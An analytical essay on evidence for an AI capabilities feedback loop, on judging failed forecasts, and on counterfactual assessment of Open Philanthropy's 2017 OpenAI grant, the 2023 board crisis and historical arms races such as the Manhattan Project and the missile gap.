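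It is unclear whether success on these tasks carries over to research. METR also gave models work that calls for judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If judgment and messy real work remain difficult for AI, they will slow any feedback loop that depends on AI doing research.

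A report METR published on 24 November concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published the loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data from 13 models. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

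There is a more ordinary explanation for this than a fast takeoff, although it looks like the start of one. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that arrived around the break in much the same way.

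The earlier part of the curve fits this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable, because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The loss data therefore miss a lot of progress during the flat years and exaggerate how much overall progress sped up in 2026. Two broader capability indices show no such break, and *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR has only a tentative explanation for the mismatch.

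More direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from inside Anthropic, but outsiders can see little of it. METR's researchers had unusual access to the company for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, summarises the finding as a rough doubling in the speed of progress, which METR guessed was mostly due to AI. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme bottleneck view, that extra research labour barely helps without more computing power. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating, which he wrote "could still go either way".

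The forum writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. AI agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so perhaps Anthropic was getting the same one-off gain from reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that on three of its four measures, capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived.

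It is hard to expect slow progress given this evidence, but the evidence is much less useful for distinguishing a feedback loop from several one-off gains, because both would make 2026 a fast year. One-off gains would run out, so in 2027 and 2028 the loss curve should flatten and the doubling time should settle. With a strong feedback loop, the doubling time should keep shrinking in those years even if computing power grows no faster than before.

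### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

When those years come, people on the losing side will probably find reasons not to change their minds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In some of his studies, he asked experts beforehand how likely various outcomes were if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Those answers give a likelihood ratio, which determines how much each outcome should change their minds. When their forecasts failed, the experts typically changed their minds much less than their own answers implied.

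Experts whose predictions had failed defended them in several ways. Some said they had been almost right. For example, those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the failed coup of August 1991 and argue that more competent plotters would have succeeded. Others said that the event would still happen and only their timing was wrong, or that an outside shock had spoiled a sound prediction.

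Any of these defences can be true. The coup might have succeeded, and a forecast of 20% is compatible with nothing happening. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the defences selectively. People whose forecasts had come true seldom wondered whether they had been lucky, which is why he gave a 1998 article on the subject the subtitle "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Someone who says that a fast takeoff nearly happened should therefore be equally willing to consider whether their own successful predictions nearly failed.

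"Only the timing was off" is a fair defence when the decision didn't depend on the date. A researcher who kept a dangerous method secret because AI might advance suddenly at some point in the next thirty years can still use this defence if no such advance has happened after ten. It doesn't work for a laboratory that skipped a two-week safety test because it expected the advance within the month, since the date was its only reason for skipping the test. The defence is also more believable if the forecaster gave a range of dates before the result and now names a new date by which they would give up the view if the advance still hasn't happened.

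The excuse that unlikely things often fail to happen works for one forecast, but becomes less convincing over many. If someone correctly gives ten independent events a 20% chance each, there is about an 11% probability that none of them happens. With twenty events, it is about 1%. So it makes sense to look at a forecaster's whole record, including the predictions they no longer mention.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are easier to judge than most because she published them with dates and probabilities. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that her forecast already felt much too conservative because a new model had reached about 12 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, well inside her original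 range, so she may have conceded too soon, though the comparison is rough because METR had added harder tasks by then.

People who expect a gradual takeoff will need the same discipline. If the doubling time falls to a few weeks in 2028, they could say they were right about the first fifteen years, or that regulators almost had time to act. Whether those defences are reasonable depends on how short a doubling time they say now would prove them wrong.

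## What insiders changed compared with what would have happened anyway

An insider's effect on an AI company is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if they hadn't taken the position. Suppose a safety researcher persuades a laboratory to release a model a month late. The researcher caused that delay if nobody else would have raised the matter, but made no difference to the date if a colleague would have won the same argument. Nobody can observe what the colleague would have done.

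### Rules for imagining another history

Historians have the same difficulty, and some dismiss counterfactuals altogether. E. H. Carr called them parlour games, because anyone can invent a past that suits their own politics. In 1996 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied expert forecasts, and Aaron Belkin set out rules to make counterfactuals less arbitrary. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, reports that later scholars have mostly kept these rules, and adds others.

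One rule for imagining what would have happened otherwise is to change as little of history as possible. To imagine Al Gore winning the 2000 American presidential election, we need to change only a few ballots in Florida. To imagine a democratic Soviet Union in 1945, we have to change so much else that we can no longer tell what democracy itself would have done. A small change is also more believable if the people involved considered it at the time and came close to making it.

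The imagined history must also fit the known facts, and its assumptions must be consistent with each other. The economist Robert Fogel estimated how America would have developed without railways, assuming that engineers would have developed the motor car instead. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that people who knew how to build cars could also have built railways.

Tetlock and Belkin also require the reasoning behind an imagined history to have testable implications for real cases. For example, the claim that one safety-minded director can restrain a chief executive applies to boards in general, so we can check it against other boards.

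Levy adds that short chains of events are safer than long ones. If a story needs six steps and each is 80% likely, the whole story is 26% likely. He also warns that history may return to its old course. Some historians think that the Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 caused the United States to escalate the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that Pleikus are like streetcars, because another one soon comes along. Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing anyway, is the same idea applied to people and money.

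### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is a good case to apply these rules to, because the funder published its reasons at the start. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" its partnership with OpenAI.

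It expected a few leading AI developers to matter a great deal, especially if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it wanted to be close enough to OpenAI to react to events. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. This argument depends on AI arriving early, not on it arriving suddenly, so evidence of a gradual takeoff doesn't refute it.

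Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Even when disclosed, such ties may lead people to overrate a partnership with their friends, so an outsider's estimate of the seat's value would have been especially useful.

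Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", and whether OpenAI seemed to be reducing the risks from AI or moving in that direction with Open Philanthropy's help. These were the right questions, but Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published any of the reviews. An Effective Altruism Forum member who searched for them found none, nor any later grant to OpenAI.

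The lack of a second grant is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was disappointed, though some people took it that way. OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 and could then raise money from investors, so even a delighted funder would have had little reason to give more. The missing review is a greater loss, because a report written in 2020 would have recorded what Open Philanthropy thought before ChatGPT and the fight over Altman's job, whereas anyone judging the grant now knows about both.

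Karnofsky discussed the grant in a 2023 interview, which a forum member quoted in a comment on *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023). He said that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, but that OpenAI had also set some important precedents. He thought taking part in its early decisions had brought benefits, though he named none. The quoted transcript is garbled where he gives his overall verdict, so it is unclear whether he counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

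### Four worlds without the grant

On the forum, people judged the grant against at least four different alternatives.

The most dramatic counterfactual is a world with no OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, thought some critics assumed this would have happened without the grant, and he put its probability at "effectively 0%". He is right that the grant didn't create OpenAI, which had existed since 2015. Another commenter asked the more careful question of whether OpenAI would have run out of money before it was impressive enough to attract Microsoft's billion-dollar investment.

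An anonymous commenter replied to Moskovitz that most critics thought OpenAI might have had less money or accepted a worse deal without the grant, and so moved more slowly. The commenter was describing what a reasonable critic might think, and didn't claim to hold the view.

Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have needed money sooner and so would have created its for-profit company before 2019. He also thought the original funders might have given more. He doubted that the grant had sped up AI and hoped it had slowed it down. He had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky before reaching these views, so he had better evidence than anyone else in the discussion, but he was also defending a grant made with his own money.

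| World without the grant | Who put it forward | What the grant changed | When the grant was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OpenAI | Nobody firmly; Moskovitz rejected it | Everything OpenAI has done | If OpenAI has been good for the world |
| A poorer, slower OpenAI | An anonymous commenter, on behalf of critics | The speed of AI, and who sat on the board | If the seat did more good than the extra speed did harm |
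| An earlier for-profit company | Moskovitz, as most likely | The date of the commercial turn, and who sat on the board | If the delay or the seat helped |
| The same money from others | Moskovitz, as another possibility | Who sat on the board, and whom Open Philanthropy seemed to endorse | If the seat did more good than the endorsement did harm |

How large the grant looks also depends on what it is compared with. It was 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI, but it paid for nearly a third of OpenAI's work in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, which was a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was about $32 million.

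The commenter who asked about Microsoft compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, so the grant paid for 30 draws. If OpenAI had no other money, 30 draws would give it a 26% chance of a breakthrough. If it could already afford 100 draws, the extra 30 would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it could already afford 1,000, the extra 30 would add about a thousandth of a percentage point. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had been on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, and had seen investors pay for a good story and modest progress.

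Judgments of the grant depend heavily on what people assume would have happened without it, as an exchange under Remmelt's post shows. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the grant quite likely Open Philanthropy's best. A forum member called NickLaing objected that even a 0.001% contribution to the AI race could make it harmful. Greenblatt answered that a 0.001% acceleration would be an excellent trade if the grant made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the true acceleration was much larger. NickLaing's tentative instinct was that the harm from a 0.1% acceleration would outweigh the benefit of that 5% increase in focus.

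These two positions are compatible. If transformative AI takes 20 years to arrive, 0.001% of that time is less than two hours and 0.1% is about a week. Suppose the extra focus on alignment makes up for four days of acceleration. The grant was harmful if OpenAI having less money would have delayed AI by a month, and beneficial if other donors would have supplied the same money. Two people can therefore agree on everything the seat achieved but disagree about whether the grant was beneficial, because they disagree about what would have happened without it.

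The rules exclude a world with no OpenAI but allow the other three, which aren't equally plausible. OpenAI later wrote that it had realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. The whole grant was worth less than a year of its spending at the 2017 rate, so it probably moved OpenAI's next fundraising by months at most. The pledges make it plausible that other money would have replaced the grant, but donors don't always pay what they pledge.

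According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI first approached it about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. It could easily have made a smaller grant for safety research and taken no board seat. That may be the alternative closest to what happened, though the forum hardly discussed it. OpenAI would still have had some of the money and endorsement, and the main difference would have been Karnofsky's absence from the board.

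Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI may have mattered more than its money. Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (April 2017) that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else from the deal. He thought this was Open Philanthropy's visible support, which newcomers to AI safety would later read as approval. He added in the comments that if the money did mean a lot, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation that he believed increased the danger. One reader asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it already had famous founders and plenty of talent.

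Hoffman wrote before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out, so his objection didn't come from hindsight. Open Philanthropy had discussed the size of the grant in some detail but had not addressed the drawback he identified. That omission suggests it took too little care, but not necessarily that it made the wrong decision. His prediction can also be tested by asking researchers who joined OpenAI in the years after the grant whether Open Philanthropy's support influenced them.

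### "It helped, but we cannot say how"

The seat's effect is the hardest to assess because the people who know most about it can't speak freely. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but he wasn't sure what he could legally share. Another forum member remembered Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to good changes but that she couldn't describe them because of a non-disclosure agreement.

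Statements by people close to Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board that it helped deserve a little weight. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they would say this if the seat had helped a great deal, and a 40% chance if it had achieved almost nothing, since people tend to believe that their own years of effort were useful. The statement is then 1.5 times as likely if the seat helped a great deal, so someone who began at even odds should now be 60% confident that it did. Minutes showing that OpenAI had decided to release a system and that Karnofsky persuaded it not to would be stronger evidence, because they might be twenty times as likely if the seat had helped a great deal as if it had achieved almost nothing.

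The critics' case is weak for the same reason. If a confidentiality agreement would have hidden any successes, the lack of published successes is little evidence that there were none. But OpenAI also had departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which restricted criticism and left them free to praise the company. Zvi Mowshowitz followed the fallout in *OpenAI #8* when these agreements became public in 2024. OpenAI appears to have withdrawn most of them since. While they were in force, praise from a former employee was weaker evidence than usual, because an unhappy colleague might have had to keep quiet.

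Open Philanthropy could have reduced this problem in 2017 by asking for the right to publish its reviews after a few years, or by having an independent reviewer read the confidential record and publish a conclusion. METR's researchers did something similar at Anthropic in 2026.

Public successes need checking too. In July 2023, a commenter under Remmelt's post said the grant seemed to have paid off because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment. Another commenter, Will Aldred, pointed out that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, spread over four years. If computing power grows 4.2-fold a year, as he assumed, the promised amount would be less than a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power four years later. Karnofsky had also left the board before OpenAI made the promise, and neither commenter showed that his work had led to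 it.

### From the board seat to November 2023

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy seems to have had no formal right to choose his successor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined later that year, and some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her.

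On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive: Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. If Toner was on the board because of the grant, the grant supplied a vote the others needed. But this account spans more than six years and relies on several guesses, and without Toner, Sutskever might have found another ally.

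Several of the people involved testified in the spring of 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause. She said the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been weighing his concerns for about a year.

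Altman returned after five days, following employee protests. By then Sutskever had signed a letter supporting his return, and he later testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner and McCauley left the board.

All of this testimony needs some caution, because directors who lost a fight have reason to blame the winner, and Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. The jury didn't settle who was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, who ran the company briefly after Altman's removal, supported the directors' account by testifying that he had sometimes deceived her and others.

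The board failed to keep the chief executive out, but one failure isn't enough to show that the seat was worthless. Suppose that people who believed in the seat gave the board a 50% chance of success if it ever tried to remove him, and sceptics gave it 10%. Believers would then have put the chance of failure at 50% and sceptics at 90%, so the failure favours the sceptics by 1.8 to 1. Bettors at the time thought it plausible that Altman would stay out, and if he had, many people would now call the grant a triumph.

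Even if Altman's removal had succeeded, it might not have made OpenAI safer. The day after he was removed, one forum member worried that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would either start a less careful lab or come back and remove the safety-minded directors. In the first case, events might have followed much the same course at another company.

The directors' knowledge before the crisis is more informative because it concerns years of ordinary work. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and wasn't surprised because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). A director can't influence the safety of a product she hasn't heard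 of, so this account, if accurate, counts against the idea that a board seat provides oversight, regardless of what the employees did in November.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report of an earlier failed attempt, in which the researchers who went on to found Anthropic asked the board to push Altman out before they left OpenAI. Two failed attempts suggest more than bad luck, although the board may simply have disagreed with the researchers.

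None of this makes the original grant imprudent. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit without investors, and its directors had good reason to think they controlled it. That changed when OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, because employees and investors then had a financial stake in who ran it. The promised three-year review was due in 2020, when Karnofsky was still a director and could have asked what would happen if the staff sided with the chief executive. If nobody asked, that failure is a stronger reason to criticize Open Philanthropy than the events of 2023 are.

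The nonprofit board survived partly because of outsiders. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes how the attorneys general of California and Delaware blocked a plan that would have sidelined the board. They attached 20 requirements to the restructuring that followed. Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee. His position is much like the one Karnofsky held, except that state officials have written some of the rules.

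### Would someone else have done the job?

Most insiders are employees of AI companies, not board members. Their effect depends on who would have filled the job instead and on what both people would otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher would do 10 units of useful safety work a year at a company and 5 at a university, while the runner-up for the job would do 8 at the company and 3 elsewhere. Together they do 13 units a year whether the researcher takes the job (10 + 3) or declines it (5 + 8). Taking the job therefore adds nothing to the total, even though the researcher does 10 units of useful work there every year. If the job would otherwise stay empty, taking it adds 5 units a year.

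The same reasoning applies to any harm the person does. In a comment on Remmelt's post, Greenblatt guessed that people from the effective altruism and longtermist communities who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He added that the grant wasn't the reason most of them were there. NickLaing was surprised that they would speed up AI so much more than whoever OpenAI would have hired instead.

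People who defend these jobs sometimes say that someone else would have done the capabilities work anyway, but that nobody else would have done the safety work. Both claims can be true if many engineers want to build powerful models and few want to study their dangers. But defenders need evidence for this, such as the number of qualified applicants for each kind of post or how long each post stayed vacant. Without it, they are assuming that staff are replaceable only when their work looks harmful.

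A better defence is that insiders' influence is concentrated in a few decisions. A safety researcher might spend five years doing what any competent colleague would have done, and then be the only person in the room willing to object to a dangerous release. Averaging their influence over time would hide this. Altman's removal in November 2023 fits the pattern, since one director's approach to another began the process and a few votes decided it. But the employee protest that brought him back was also a rare moment of influence. Having more insiders at such a moment helps only if they use their influence well.

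This defence is hard to test because, even if it is right, most insiders will have nothing to show. If one insider has a 2% chance of ever changing a major decision, a career without such a moment is almost no evidence against the strategy. With 50 such insiders whose chances are independent, there is a 36% probability that none ever does. A record without a single case would therefore be about 2.7 times as likely if insiders never matter. To make the test fair, insiders could write down beforehand which decisions they hope to influence and what would make them resign.

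Another test is whether safety staff's work continues after they leave, as it should if they are replaceable. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the company dissolved her team and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. The Mendocino Voice reports that OpenAI offered the members a chance to find other jobs there, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, and left. If OpenAI didn't resume that work elsewhere, the teams had been doing something that others wouldn't have done, but they lacked the influence to keep it going.

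## Whether rivals would have raced regardless

People who defend racing make the replaceability argument about a whole laboratory or country instead of one employee.

### The four premises

The argument for racing has four premises: a rival is close to building the technology, the rival would be less careful with it, entering the race won't speed the rival up, and the new entrant will use its lead well.

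Spies, defectors and published research can reveal how close a rival is. The rival's past conduct is some evidence of how careful it would be. The third premise is the hardest to check, because once a developer has entered the race, nobody can observe how fast the rival would have gone without that developer. The fourth concerns the developer's own behaviour, so the developer can at least say in advance what it would do with a lead.

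Suppose a rival working alone would finish in ten years. A second developer enters, expecting to finish in eight and spend its two-year lead on safety. The rival notices, doubles its budget and finishes in seven years, while the second developer also speeds up and finishes in six and a half. The second developer's lead has shrunk to six months, and the technology has arrived three and a half years earlier than it would have if the rival had worked alone. An observer who sees only that the two finished six months apart may conclude that the rival was close all along, because the result would look the same if the rival had been going to take seven years regardless.

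Staying out of a race doesn't always slow the rival either, because the rival acts on what it believes about the other side, and it may be wrong. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, describes how the United States gave up its biological weapons after President Nixon announced the decision in 1969. Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat, and partly for that reason they built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

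Belfield's two main examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the American missile build-up that began in the late 1950s. In both cases, people who feared a totalitarian rival helped their own country sprint, and records that became available later showed that the rival wasn't sprinting.

### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Scientists in Germany had split uranium in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, worked there. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many physicists who had fled to America thought Germany might be two years ahead. Leo Szilard, who had earlier tried to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret, helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously. Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941.

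That winter, German officials reviewed their own uranium research and concluded that it couldn't produce a bomb in time to affect the war. The army handed the project to a civilian research council, as Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) recounts. In June 1942 Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and a military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the idea of a German bomb to that meeting. Research on reactors continued, but Germany never mounted an industrial effort comparable to the American one.

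The Allies took more than two years to find this out, partly because of secrecy. The Manhattan Project couldn't tell military intelligence about atomic energy, so intelligence officers couldn't judge what the Germans were doing. The project didn't set up its own intelligence mission, Alsos, until late 1943. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to have one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

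One reader of Belfield's essay accused him of hindsight bias, arguing that the decision to build the bomb was right given the danger of a Nazi monopoly. Belfield agreed that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante". The delay in looking for evidence is easier to criticise, because it was obvious in 1942 that the evidence would be valuable whatever it showed. Allied spies might still have failed to get it in wartime.

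The third premise seems to have held for Germany, but only barely. After the review, German physicists risked losing their exemption from service at the front, so they began promoting their research. They emphasised how powerful atomic bombs would be and warned that the Americans, who had far greater resources, were apparently working on them. Speer decided to fund the research generously. Fear of an American project therefore helped keep German research going, although it didn't restart a race for the bomb. It is unclear how much the Germans knew about the American project. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on the question. He points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb doesn't prove ignorance, since officials may have had reports and not believed them.

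The premise that rivals would have raced regardless is much weaker for the Soviet Union, which wasn't the rival the Manhattan Project scientists had in mind. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Belfield credits its speed to spying on the project. He thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That estimate assumes nobody would have funded such an effort in peacetime, which is plausible but hard to establish, because the Cold War might have created a new reason to fund one.

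### What happened when the German threat disappeared

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard its director, General Leslie Groves, say over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By then Rotblat also doubted that Germany could build a bomb first, because even the Americans were taking so long. He stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut", according to an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

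In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat writes that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted he tell nobody why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Other scientists had given him their reasons for staying. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of their colleagues had no moral qualms.

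The war with Japan may have been a good reason to continue the project, but racing Germany no longer was. Anyone judging the project therefore has at least two decisions to assess, starting and continuing, and starting could have been prudent even if continuing was not. Rotblat's departure also shows how secrecy can keep new evidence from affecting a race. His colleagues might have reconsidered their positions if they had heard his reasons, though the motives he attributes to them suggest that few would have followed him.

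### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy American bombers on the ground. The table gives their estimates of how many ICBMs or launchers the Soviet Union had in mid-1961.

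| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs around mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Intelligence agencies jointly | Up to 500 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 |
| Known later | | 4 |

The figures for 1960 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The first estimate and the true count are in Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA. The United States had 42 ICBMs in mid-1961, about ten times as many as the Soviet Union.

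Some alarm was reasonable in late 1957. American analysts could detect missile tests, but they couldn't see factories or most possible Soviet launch sites. According to an internal review from 1968, preserved in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. The analysts also decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles didn't mean there were none.

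That reasoning is sound when nobody can look, but it gets weaker as the search improves. If photographs cover half the places where a missile site could be, one site has an even chance of escaping notice, but ten sites placed independently have only about a one in a thousand chance of all escaping. In April 1960 a group of military and intelligence analysts reported that the only operational Soviet site they could identify was the test range at Tyuratam. The official estimate for the following year stayed at 140 to 200.

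When the Soviets all but stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, US analysts drew opposite conclusions. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had technical problems, while the Air Force thought it was finished and already going into service. Analysts also tended to assume the worst plausible case, because they believed an overestimate would only lead to more defence than the country needed.

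The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. It also says that Americans were comparing the missiles the Soviets could possibly build with those their own government planned to build. The larger numbers helped the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, and the Democrats, who were campaigning against a Republican administration. So someone judging the episode could reasonably excuse the first estimate but be much less forgiving of politicians who kept repeating the highest figures in 1960. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that John F. Kennedy knew nothing of the doubts until he became president.

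Satellite photographs settled most of the question in 1961. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces that September's estimate, in which analysts said they now had good coverage of more than half the likely deployment areas. They concluded that in about 1958 the Soviets had chosen to deploy only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model. They expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and a later estimate published by the State Department put the number at 105 to 120 that October.

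The new information changed the estimates much more than it changed the American build-up. That autumn, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* still recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, knew that the Soviet programme was "deliberately paced, not a crash program". He wanted a force that could survive a Soviet attack and strike back, which didn't depend on a missile gap. But he also wrote that the United States would detect any much larger Soviet build-up in time to expand its own, which weakened the case for buying so many missiles in advance.

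Carl Kaysen, who worked in Kennedy's White House, says in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and his colleagues accepted McNamara's aim but thought 500 or 600 land-based missiles would be enough. He attributes the larger number partly to what Kennedy had said in the campaign and to pressure from the Air Force, which wanted far more. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, written that year, records the same split, with the military services calling the programme too small and several of the president's staff calling it too big. There were 1,000 Minutemen on alert by the end of 1967, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*.

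The Soviets levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, then built up again and reached 1,450 in 1971. It is unclear whether the American missiles caused this. Garthoff writes that American analysts almost never considered that Soviet programmes might be reactions to American ones. McNamara did, noting that future Soviet numbers would be "influenced by our own decisions". On the other hand, analysts believed in 1961 that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers. Satellite counts of missiles couldn't show how many the Soviets would have built if the Americans had stopped at 500. The best evidence would be Soviet plans from before and after the leadership learned of the American programme.

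These two cases can't show that people usually imagine races. A reader objected that Belfield had based his lessons on two cases that supported them. The United States had also made the opposite mistake, expecting the Soviets to need a decade after the war to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he meant the cases as warnings and wasn't claiming a general pattern.

### How Google responded to ChatGPT

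AI companies haven't opened their archives, but journalists have documented part of Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to present more than 20 AI products that year, speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical, and reconsider how much risk to accept. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into its search engine, and its head, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

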